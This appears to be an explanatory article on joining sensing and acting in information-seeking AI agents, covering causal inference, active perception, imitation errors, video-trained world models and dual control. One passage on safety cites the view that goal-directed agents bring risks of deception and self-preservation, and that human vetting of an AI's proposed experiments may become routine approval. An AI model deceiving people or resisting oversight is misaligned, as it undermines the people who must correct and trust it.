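# Coupling Perception with Action in AI Agents That Seek Information

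## What does it mean to separate or couple sensing and acting?

In AI, a system perceives when it takes in data about the world, such as camera images, text or instrument readings. It acts when it does anything that changes the world or changes which data it receives next. A program that forecasts rain from satellite pictures almost only perceives, while a warehouse robot perceives and acts many times a second. Designers disagree about how closely to join the two. In a separated design, one system works out what is going on and another party, often a person, decides what to do about it. In a coupled design, the same system also acts to get the data it needs, by asking a question, moving a camera or running an experiment, and uses the result to choose its next action.

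Whether a system couples sensing with acting affects how much it can learn and how much harm it can do. A system that can act on its surroundings may discover things it could not have learned from any collection of records. It may also break something in the process, or cause much more serious harm if it is capable enough and pursues the wrong goal.

### A machine with four objects

A small puzzle can be used to define most of the terms in this section. Developmental psychologists have long studied how children work out causes by showing them a box that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave an online version of this puzzle to 306 adults and also tested six language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text) on it. The box comes with four objects, two of which can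 switch it on and two of which do nothing. Under the AND rule, the box switches on only when both working objects are on it, while under the OR rule either one is enough. A test means putting some of the objects on the box and seeing whether it switches on.

The four objects are A, B, C and D. Here, a hypothesis is a pair of objects and a rule that together fully describe the machine. There are 6 possible pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD) and 2 possible rules, so a player who knows that exactly two objects matter starts with 12 hypotheses. Samiei and colleagues count 32 because their players did not know this and had to consider all 16 possible sets of objects, each with 2 rules.

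Someone with no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another gives each a probability of 1/12. Evidence then shifts those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before seeing the evidence e, P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(h | e) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose we put A and B on the machine and it turns on. Six hypotheses predicted this: the pair AB under AND, and every pair except CD under OR. The other six predicted that the machine would stay off, so their probabilities drop to zero and those of the remaining six rise to 1/6 each. The probability of the OR rule rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability that A is a working object rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

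Real evidence is usually noisier than this. Suppose a loose wire keeps the machine dark one time in ten when it should light up. If A and B then go on the machine and it stays dark, the six hypotheses that predicted a lit machine remain possible, but their combined probability falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

### Watching, testing and acting

If A and B were already on the machine when the learner walked in, seeing it run is an observation, because the learner receives data without having changed what produced them. Putting A and B on the machine and watching what follows is an intervention, written do(X = x), where X is the variable that someone sets from outside and x is its value. In this puzzle, the arithmetic is the same in both cases if whoever left the objects there picked them blindly, but in general it can differ. An information-seeking action is one that a system takes mainly for what it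 will reveal. Such actions include interventions, but also turning a camera or asking a question.

In active learning, the learner chooses which data to get next, while in passive learning the learner has no part in choosing the data. This differs from the distinction between intervention and observation, though the two are easy to confuse, because a passive learner can learn from someone else's interventions. In an experiment by Samiei and colleagues, 102 people chose their own tests and stopped when they liked. Another 102 each watched the tests and outcomes of one person from the first group, so they learned passively even though all the data they saw came from interventions.

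A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens, including what follows from actions. The posterior over the 12 hypotheses serves as a world model of the machine. After A and B have switched the machine on, the posterior gives a 1/3 chance that C alone would do so, and making this prediction does not require moving C. An agent is a system that also picks actions in pursuit of a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals". A system can therefore have an excellent world model without being an agent.

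### Three places where coupling can occur

Sensing and acting can be coupled during training. A robot that learns by copying recorded demonstrations makes small errors that lead it into situations the demonstrators never met, where it performs badly. The AEI Team's survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a remedy from the robot-learning literature called DAgger. The partly trained robot runs, an expert labels the right action for each situation it reaches, and training resumes with those labels added. The robot's own behaviour therefore determines which new situations it learns from.

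Sensing and acting can also be coupled when a model is used after training, and they can be coupled at one stage but not the other. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 72,000 recorded turns of a number game in which a player proposes tests to discover a hidden rule. The proposals came from a larger model, or from the same model under a different prompt, and the students learned to imitate them. The researchers then gave the students a version of the object machine, on which each one alternated between guessing and testing for 45 rounds. So the students learned passively in training and actively in use. Developers also commonly do the opposite, rewarding a language model for attempts that succeed and then deploying it only to answer questions.

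A system can choose every test and have a person run them. If the person does what the system proposed and reports the results honestly, the system learns as much as it would by running the tests itself. But relying on a person adds time, and the person can refuse.

### Four arrangements

These choices combine in many ways, but four combinations cover most of the debate.

Sensing and acting are most separated in a predictor trained on a fixed dataset. For the machine, this would be a system that receives a logbook of past trials and gives the probability that the next one will succeed. The obvious present-day example is a large language model at the end of its first stage of training, which has learned to continue text from documents it did not select. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, 2024) describes generative AI as learning passive models in this sense, and contrasts them with the models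 in living organisms, which have to predict and control how the organism's own actions will affect what it senses.

The next step towards coupling is a predictor that proposes tests for people to run. It reads the logbook, infers that trying C alone would be informative, and suggests it. A human then decides whether to run the test. Bengio and colleagues have proposed a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, whose predictions would be used to design experiments that human scientists would carry out.

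An agent limited to reading and asking has more freedom. It could open the logbook at any page, go from there to another, and ask the operator what happened on Tuesday, but it could not touch the machine. OpenAI's deep research feature in ChatGPT, which came out in February 2025, is close to this. It may ask the user to clarify the task, then it searches the web, uses what it reads to choose the next search, and writes a report. An agent that only reads and asks still has a few ways of changing things, since a question can change the person who hears it and a search reaches somebody else's computer.

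The last kind of agent is free to change things in order to learn. The six language models in the study by Samiei and colleagues did this on a small scale. In 48 games each, they added and removed objects in a text simulation, ran tests and read the outcomes. Coding agents do it in real work whenever they run a program to see how it fails and use the error message to decide what to try next. In robotics, this is still largely a goal. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* grades robots from level 0, where a human steers every movement, to level 5, full generality. It places gathering missing information and checking the result of each step at level 4. The survey found no evidence of a robot working at that level, unattended and for long, across a broad and tested domain. Current demonstrations mostly involve limited sets of tasks, short deployments or controlled surroundings.

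### Gibson, Bajcsy and the sense-plan-act robots

The case for coupling began in psychology. In 1962 the Cornell psychologist James J. Gibson showed that people tell objects apart better when they feel them actively than when someone presses the objects against their skin. *Pre-Gibsonian observations on active touch* (2016) traces the idea back to German-language research from the early nineteenth century. In *On Exploratory vs. Performatory Manipulation*, an unpublished manuscript, Gibson (1963) separated two uses of the hand by their purpose: "information in one case and achievement in the other". The same movement can serve either purpose, so the definition of an information-seeking action has to mention the action's main purpose. Gibson's 1966 book, *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*, extended the idea to all the senses. It distinguished stimulation that the world imposes on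 a passive observer from stimulation that an observer obtains by looking, sniffing or reaching. On this view, the eye is like a camera only if the camera aims and focuses itself and turns away from whatever is uninteresting.

Ruzena Bajcsy, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, carried the argument into engineering. In *Active Perception*, Bajcsy (1988) complained that most work on machine perception analysed passively sampled data, whereas "We do not just see, we look." *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) defines an active perceiver as one that knows why it wishes to sense, then chooses what to perceive, and determines how, when and where. The "why" matters most, because almost any robot meets at least one of the other conditions, and a camera sweeping a room on a fixed schedule does not count. The paper gives the example of a program that recognises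 knives in pictures and is right 90 percent of the time. That is good enough for searching an image collection, but a robot making a salad would reach for the wrong thing one time in ten, so it should look again from another side or move the bowl that hides the knife. The paper does not claim that looking again always helps. Tsotsos had proved in 1992 that interpreting a guided series of images can take far less computation than interpreting a single one, but only under certain conditions.

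The rival design passes a finished percept to a separate planner. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes this "sense-plan-act" scheme as the dominant view up to the mid-1980s. Sensors feed a world model, the model feeds a planner, the planner feeds the motors, and nothing flows back. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) says that the planner in early mobile robots could ignore the actual world and operate in the model. These robots were very slow, and the world could change while they planned. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", the need to chase a robot to press its emergency stop button after a wrong turn. Brooks built robots that tied sensors closely to motors and kept almost no model. They avoided obstacles quickly, but there is no record of a flawless run by the most ambitious one, a soda-can collector named Herbert. By the late 1990s the standard was a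 compromise, with fast feedback at the bottom, slow planning at the top and a layer between them to choose the next behaviour. Not every robot fits neatly under one label. Brooks uses Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, as an example of planning inside a model, while Bajcsy and colleagues cite it as an ancestor of active perception because it could plan how to use its own sensors.

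### Does separation cost capability, and does it buy safety?

People who favour coupling tend to think that a system which never acts will understand less. Pezzulo argues that genuine understanding depends on an organism constantly testing its best models by intervening. Samiei and colleagues' results with the object machine offer some support. Under the AND rule, 69 percent of the people who chose their own tests identified both working objects, against 45 percent of those who watched the same tests. But both groups had identical evidence, so a system that applied Bayes' rule exactly would have reached the same posterior whether it chose the tests or watched them. Acting helps such a system only by getting it better data, which a person could collect on its behalf. Bengio and colleagues accordingly deny that good hypotheses and good experiments require human-like agency.

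They want separation for safety, holding that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting because the dangers they fear most, such as deception and self-preservation, come with having goals in the world. How much safety separation would provide depends on whether it can be maintained in practice. Predictions influence the people who read them, and the scientists who are supposed to vet each proposed test may get used to approving whatever appears. There is also a safety argument for coupling, since an agent that is unsure what its users want can stop and ask them, whereas a predictor with a fixed dataset is limited to that data.

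## What can acting teach that watching cannot?

A learner cannot answer some questions by watching, no matter how much it observes. Suppose two indicator lights, X and Y, are each on half the time and agree 90 percent of the time. X may come on at random and cause Y to match it nine times in ten, or Y may cause X in the same way. Under either wiring, both lights are on 45 percent of the time, both are off 45 percent of the time, and each kind of mismatch occurs 5 percent of the time. Any record of the lights is therefore equally probable under both wirings, so by Bayes' rule even a million observations leave the odds between them unchanged.

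Now someone switches X on by hand, an intervention written do(X = 1). This overrides whatever normally sets X and leaves the rest of the wiring alone. If X causes Y, then Y comes on with probability 0.9, as before. If Y causes X, forcing X on does not affect Y, which is on with probability 0.5. Suppose Y is on in nine trials out of ten. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, if X causes Y, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if Y causes X. The evidence favours "X causes Y" by about 40 to 1, so someone who started at even odds should now be 97.5 percent sure. If Y had been on in only five of the ten trials, the evidence would have favoured "Y causes X" by about 165 to 1.

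P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the share of cases with Y on among those where X happened to be on, and it is 0.9 under both wirings. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the share with Y on when someone has forced X on, and it depends on which way the wire runs.

A third possibility is that a hidden power supply drives both lights. Forcing X on would then leave Y at 0.5, just as if Y caused X. To tell these two cases apart, an agent has to force Y on as well and see whether X follows.

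The same ambiguity can mislead a learned world model. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) simulated a system of four objects and three irrelevant variables, and made the irrelevant variables change in step with the agent's actions in the training data. One model had to select a single variable that each action affected directly, and in every test case it selected an irrelevant one. Resani and Shi then ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the action and once without, and used the difference to label which variable the action affected first. With those labels, the model identified the right object in 99.95 percent of cases. The method requires returning to exactly the same state, which is possible in a suitable simulator but not in a real kitchen or laboratory.

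### How many experiments are enough?

More variables mean more possible causal relations to test, but the number of experiments need not grow in proportion. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number needed to find every causal relation among N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, when N is more than two. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of each other, log₂(N) + 1 experiments suffice, with the logarithm rounded down. For eight variables, seven experiments suffice when each randomises one variable, and four suffice when there is no limit. For a thousand variables, the numbers are 999 and 10.

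Testing many pairs of variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. To test one pair, an experimenter randomises the first variable and leaves the second alone. If the second responds, the first affects it. If it does not, the second may affect the first, or neither may affect the other, so the pair needs another test, either by randomising the second variable or by observing both without intervening. Randomising both at once gives no information about that pair.

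Suppose we number eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one of the three experiments randomises only one of the two variables. But variable 111 is randomised every time, so these experiments can't show what affects it. A fourth round, in which the experimenter only watches, fills that gap.

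These figures assume that the variables have no hidden common causes and no feedback loops among them, and that the sample is not selected in a way that distorts their relationships. Each "experiment" is a whole study with enough trials to establish exactly which variables are statistically independent, so the ten flicks of the light switch would be part of one experiment.

### When watching is enough

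Under the same assumptions, observation alone determines the direction of some arrows. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler on a random timer both wet the grass, but they are unrelated overall. Among days when the grass is wet, though, learning that it did not rain makes it very likely that the sprinkler ran. This pattern appears when two variables share an effect, but not when the variables form a chain in which each affects the next. Observation cannot distinguish a chain from its reverse, however, and the pattern never appears if every variable is directly connected to every other, which is the worst case in the count above.

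Observation can reveal more under stronger assumptions. Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that observations determine the whole causal graph if each variable is a linear function of its causes plus independent noise, and the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). If such a relationship is fitted in the wrong direction, the leftover errors still depend on the supposed cause, which reveals the correct direction. This method can't help with the two lights because they are symmetrical. Timing can help too, since an effect does not come before its cause. A recording in which X always changes a moment before Y rules out "Y causes X", although a hidden power supply could still drive both and reach X first.

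All of these methods depend on assumptions that may be impossible to check from the data. An intervention requires fewer assumptions because the experimenter knows what determined the value of X.

### A system's own outputs are interventions

A system that learned from recordings can also fail once it starts to act. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item from the items so far, so it can imitate an expert by predicting the expert's next action and then taking it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that this can go wrong when the expert knew something the model cannot see.

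In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so the opened box contains the prize in every recording. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks, say, box 1. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. The correct probability is still 1/2. To avoid this error, Ortega and colleagues enter the choice as do(A = 1), where A is the box opened. The model's choice did not depend on where the prize was, so the model can learn the prize's location only from what it finds in the box.

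The error can survive contact with real results. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. A recorded expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model starts with a 20 percent probability that machine 3 is best, plays it and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the new probability is

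(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3.

Losing has made the model more confident in machine 3. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out and the probability falls to about 8 percent. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model that counted its own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two runs, while the other version ended up on the best machine in all three. Six runs only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic holds generally.

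Something similar can happen in conversation. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot says, as a guess, that cheeseburgers are on the menu. In its training data, people who wrote such sentences had usually seen a menu. If the chatbot treats its guess as if it also came from someone who had seen the menu, it will go on to describe the cheeseburgers with unjustified confidence.

More recordings do not fix this, because they all lack the hidden knowledge. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to let the model act during training. At each step the model makes its own choice, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what the right choice would have been. In practice this resembles DAgger, the robot-training method in which an expert labels the situations the robot gets itself into. The more recent *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) supports the distinction, citing a proof that imitators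 which act during training can eventually match an expert who has extra information, while those that learn only from recordings can learn to rely on misleading features.

The problem does not always arise. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which plain copying matches the expert, mainly that no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and the results. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. The risk is small for a robot that copies someone stacking blocks in plain view, but larger for one that copies a doctor without seeing the patient's file that the doctor has read.

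### Kittens and people

In the best-known animal experiment on this question, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein studied ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark (*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, 1963). Each pair spent about three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a mechanical linkage carried the other in a small gondola, so that both moved through much the same scene. Only the walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface, blink at looming objects and avoid an apparent drop.

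This is weaker evidence that perception requires action than people often claim. The carried kittens' deficit was brief, since they too passed the tests after two days of moving freely in a lit room. They may also have paid less attention to a scene they could not control. And the tests measured whether kittens could guide their bodies by sight, which requires knowing how their own movements change what they see. The carried kittens had no chance to learn this because moving their legs did not change their view.

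Samiei and colleagues controlled the evidence more tightly in their four-object study of people, where watchers saw exactly what the active players saw. Under the AND rule, active players found the right objects more often than watchers did, 69 percent against 45, with 51 people in each group. The 24-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the true difference could easily be much smaller or larger. A likely reason for the gap is that active players test hypotheses they already have in mind, while a watcher has to work out why someone else tried C and D together. The watchers' disadvantage would then come from limits of human attention and memory.

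A third group of 102 people proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's. Only 12 percent of those with the AND rule found the right objects. They also chose the right rule less often (57 percent) than the watchers (69 percent) or the active players (82 percent). Samiei and colleagues conclude that people have to see the results of their own tests, not only plan them.

A simpler explanation is that the experiment may have given people in this group false evidence. The paper does not say whether they could see which objects had really been on the machine. Suppose they could not, and A and B are the working objects under the AND rule. One person proposes C and D, their partner in the active group tests A and B, and the machine lights up. Even a perfect reasoner who believed that C and D had been tested would rule out the true answer, because under that answer C and D alone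 would have left the machine dark. The group's 12 percent result is also lower than the 1 in 6 expected from guessing pairs at random. If they could see the real tests, their evidence was as good as the watchers', and planning one test while interpreting another probably confused them.

The third group does not show, in either case, what happens when a learner proposes tests and someone else carries them out faithfully. Finding out would require a fourth group, whose members receive the true results of their own proposals from a partner. That comparison would be the most useful one for anyone who wants an AI system to design experiments and people to run them.

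All six language models played actively. The table shows how often they and the active people got both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
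| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average person under both rules, and the other models fell well behind it under the AND rule. When GPT-5 succeeded under the AND rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 8.5 for the six best people. All the models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Each model also played the same six set-ups four times per rule, so its 24 games are weaker evidence than games by 24 different people would be. Samiei and colleagues write that the models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. But they describe no runs in which a model watched someone else's tests, so we cannot tell from the study how much a model gains or loses by acting.

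### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a system can learn from recordings how to experiment well. Their agents never acted during training. They learned to predict the actions of an expert, which first set each variable in turn and watched what changed, then used what it had found to make one particular variable as large as possible.

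The main experiment used five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. In all the training recordings, D had no influence on E, direct or indirect. The agent was then asked to maximise E in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. To succeed, it had to discover this link through its own tests and then use it. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had previously given the highest value.

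A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to test each marked variable once and ignore the others, even for combinations it had not seen in training. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could also learn an experimental strategy from a few worked examples in its prompt if the examples included explanations.

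This fits with the prize-or-frog problem. Lampinen and colleagues' expert had to discover the causal links by experiment, and the agent could run the same experiments, so the expert knew nothing that the agent couldn't find out. The recordings also contained many interventions. If the recordings had shown an expert who was told the causal links in advance and went straight to the best action, the agent would have had no experiments to copy.

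Other results are less encouraging. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues on a machine like the one with four objects. In that work, agents trained by imitation or by trial and error handled the causal structures they had seen but failed on held-out ones. Lampinen and colleagues note that one of the imitation-trained agents did somewhat better when forced to explore. Agents can therefore learn to experiment by watching, but they seem to need many varied demonstrations of good experiments, like the recorded tests on which Jhaveri and colleagues trained language models.

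### How much action data do video-trained models need?

Work on robots gives a more practical measure of how much an agent can learn by watching. The internet holds a huge amount of video, but almost none of it records the commands that produced each movement. Researchers therefore train a world model mainly on video, then add a small amount of data in which every action is recorded.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model with more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot data. The model first learned to predict hidden parts of videos from the visible parts. It predicted them in a compressed code that omits unpredictable details such as individual leaves. The researchers then froze this part of the model and trained a second network to predict how the code would change after a given movement of a robot arm. The robot data came from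 people operating an arm by remote control, and included failures as well as successes.

To control an arm, the system is given a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one predicted to end closest to the goal, and repeats the process with a new camera image. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It reached the right place in every trial, picked up a cup in 65 percent and a box in 25 percent, and moved a cup to a new place in 80 percent, though for that last task the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. Octo, a robot model trained to copy demonstrations, succeeded in 15 percent of trials on both cup tasks. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well for the new system.

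Researchers can measure this more exactly in games, where they can hide the record of actions and see what a model fails to learn without it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a model, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players mine materials and build with them. In one experiment, they revealed the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only part of the video, then measured how well the model predicted what an action would do. On their scale, 0 percent is a model that saw no actions and 100 percent is one that saw them all. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53 percent on one measure of image accuracy and 75 percent on another. With 100 hours, about 4 percent of the total, it scored 85 and 100 percent. What it learned also carried over to parts of the game for which it had seen no actions,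 where it scored 76 and 80 percent.

These figures measure how well the model predicts, and playing well is harder. The full Dreamer 4 agent learned from all the recorded actions, then practised inside its own world model without playing the real game. It was the first to obtain a diamond that way, but did so in only 0.7 percent of hour-long episodes. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), used no human data and learned to find diamonds by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps.

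In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot world model at NVIDIA on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people, then adapted it with a smaller set of robot data. They found that predicting the next frame taught the model some physics but left it worse at responding to commands. So they added a network that compresses the change between two frames into a short code, which stands in for the missing action. This helps, but the code can also capture changes that no action caused. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) explains that training rewards the code for storing anything that helps predict the next frame, including a moving background or a shaking camera. The problem is the same as with the two lights, because the camera and the hand move together.

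More video can improve a model's predictions, but it cannot teach the model motions that are missing from the video. *OpenNWM* (2026) reports that using four times as much unlabelled video, with the same amount of action data, brought a navigation model's predictions about 6 percent closer to the real images. *Action Forcing* (2026), which recovers camera movements from ordinary footage, notes that its method cannot learn a motion that never occurs in that footage. A June survey, *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), still lists recorded actions as a major bottleneck, particularly for driving and robotics.

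In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues at MIT (2026) dropped recorded actions altogether. Their system, Mirror, has two parts. A planner learns from video what a skilled player would see next, and a translator learns which keys and mouse movements would make that happen. The translator starts untrained. It takes the planned next frame, guesses an action and tries it in the game. The result usually differs from the plan, but the system still learns what that action does. The planner then plans again from wherever the player ended up, and the process repeats.

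This works only if the actions vary somewhat at random. Suppose the translator does not know how to mine a block. The planner keeps showing the block breaking, and the translator keeps choosing the wrong keys. It could repeat this mistake forever, but random variation eventually makes it press the right key, which breaks the block and gives the translator an example to learn from.

After five hours of play, Mirror found a cave in 82 percent of attempts and built a waterfall in 36 percent. A version whose translator learned from recorded human actions reached 91 and 45 percent. In the longer survival game, with a hand-written program choosing the next subgoal, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6 percent of episodes after about 140 hours of play, but it found no diamonds. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the video planner with an expert player running in a copy of the game, the system found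 diamonds after about 80 hours, which suggests that the planner was the main limitation. With recorded actions and no play, their system found diamonds in 5.5 percent of episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate.

So a system can learn what to do mostly by watching. To learn what its own controls do, it needs examples that include actions, either from people operating the same controls or from its own attempts. Neither set of examples has to be large. But nearly all these tests involve familiar physics and skills that people have filmed many times, so they provide little evidence about finding a causal relationship that nobody has recorded.

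### What needs action in training, and what needs it in use

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of what determines its payoff if it makes near-optimal decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment. For a perfectly optimal agent, the model is exact. People sometimes take this theorem to mean that a capable agent must have learned by acting.

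In the example of the two lights, suppose an agent sees X and can pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if Y matches X. It should take the bet, because the lights match 90 percent of the time. Then someone starts setting X by tossing a coin. If X causes Y, the lights still match 90 percent of the time and the agent should keep betting. If Y causes X, they now match only half the time and it should stop. An agent that makes the right choice after every such change must represent the direction of causation in some form, and an outsider could work out that direction by watching how it bets. If nobody interferes with the lights, the agent needs only the correlation.

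The theorem concerns what a robust agent has learned but does not specify the source of that knowledge. It could have come from the agent's own experiments, from records of other people's experiments, or from observations combined with the right assumptions. The proof is also limited to tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, such as a bet on a light, and to agents that can adjust their decisions to each change.

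A system can therefore get most of its causal knowledge in training from other people's interventions, provided the records show which variables they set and what happened afterward. The case for letting it act in training is strongest when it imitates experts who know more than it can see. Recordings leave out the reasons for these experts' choices, so the system has to make its own choices and have someone correct them.

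Once in use, a system may face a new situation whose causes it cannot work out from any existing record. It could have studied every earlier circuit and still not know which of two lights in a new one drives the other. Lampinen and colleagues found the same with their agents, which had to intervene in each new system because observing it was not enough. A person can do the intervening, though, as long as the system gets an honest report of what followed.

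## How does a system decide what to ask or test next?

Whoever carries out the tests, someone or something has to choose them. For one large class of control problems, though, a system can ignore what its actions will reveal and still act as well as possible. Consider a ship that should follow a straight line. Waves push it sideways, a GPS receiver reports its position with some error, and turning the wheel moves it sideways by a known amount. Let x be the ship's true distance to the right of the line, x̂ the best estimate of x, P the variance of the error in that estimate, and u the distance by which the wheel moves the ship. The expected squared distance from the line after the move is

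E[(x + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + P

Suppose the estimate is 10 metres and P is 9, so the typical error is 3 metres. The wheel affects only the first term, so the best move is 10 metres to the left, just as it would be if the estimate were exact. The move shifts the ship and the estimate equally, so it does not change the error. The next GPS reading will be equally informative wherever the ship is.

Under the separation principle, one engineer can design the program that estimates the position while another designs the program that steers, and the combined system performs no worse for it. Certainty equivalence means acting on the best estimate as if it were the truth. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) note in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* that this policy is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

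The separation depends on these conditions. If there were rocks just to the right of the line, the cost would no longer be quadratic, and the ship should keep further left when its position is less certain. The engineers could still work apart, but the steering program would need P as well as x̂. If the GPS were more accurate in some places than in others, even this weaker separation would fail, because steering would affect the accuracy of the position estimate. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) analyses such a case.

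### Turning the wheel to learn how the ship steers

Separation also fails when nobody knows what the wheel does. Suppose the steering may be wired backwards, so that a turn to the left is equally likely to move the ship left or right. The ship is 10 metres from the line and has two moves left, and the cost is the squared distance after each move. Leave out the waves and the GPS error for now. The expected squared distance after a move of u metres is

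½(10 + u)² + ½(10 − u)² = 100 + u²

This is smallest when u is zero. A controller that looks only one move ahead therefore leaves the wheel alone, learns nothing, and does the same on the second move, for a total cost of 200. A controller that looks two moves ahead can turn the wheel enough to move the ship one metre. The ship ends up 9 or 11 metres from the line, at an average cost of 101, and its new position reveals the wiring. The second move then brings it back to the line at zero cost. The test adds 1 to the cost of the first move and saves 100 on the second. With a noisy GPS, a one-metre move might be too small to detect, and the ship would need a larger one, which would add more to the first cost.

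The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control in the early 1960s, because each action both steers the system and gathers information about it. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described a controller that combines "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state.

A system usually learns more from larger actions. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, a controller chooses an input u and observes y = θu + e, where θ is the unknown strength of the control and e is noise with variance 1. If the controller's uncertainty about θ has variance P before the input, it has variance P / (1 + Pu²) after the controller observes y. Starting from P = 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

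*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) compares two simpler policies for a system like this. Suppose the ship is again 10 metres off, and the strength of its steering has an estimated mean of 1 and a variance of 4. Certainty equivalence treats the strength as exactly 1 and sets the wheel to −10. Because the variance is so high, the expected squared distance afterwards is 400, four times what it would be if the wheel were left at zero. A "cautious" controller takes the variance into account and sets the wheel to −2, which reduces the expected squared distance to 80. But as the variance grows, the cautious controller's moves shrink towards zero, so it stops learning when its estimate is most uncertain. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

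Looking further ahead solves this in principle, but Klenske and Hennig note that exact dual control is practically unsolvable in most cases. Even in their simplest example, with one unknown number and two moves, the expected cost has no closed form. In *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, Åström and Helmersson (1986) computed the optimal policy numerically for another one-dimensional system.

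A controller does not always have a reason to experiment, even if its actions would be informative. The control theorists Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that certainty equivalence is optimal only when actions have no effect on later estimation errors, but Derpich and Yüksel found a counterexample. Wang and colleagues examine a single decision in which acting on the best estimate gives the lowest immediate cost. They show that this choice remains optimal if the expected future cost is the same however much the action reveals. For example, suppose the ship's owner will pay a fine that depends only on how the steering is wired. Discovering the wiring early would not change the fine, so it gives no reason to turn the wheel.

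### What is a test worth?

Information has practical value only if it could change a later decision. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard used this idea to measure the value of information by how much better one expects to decide after a test than without it.

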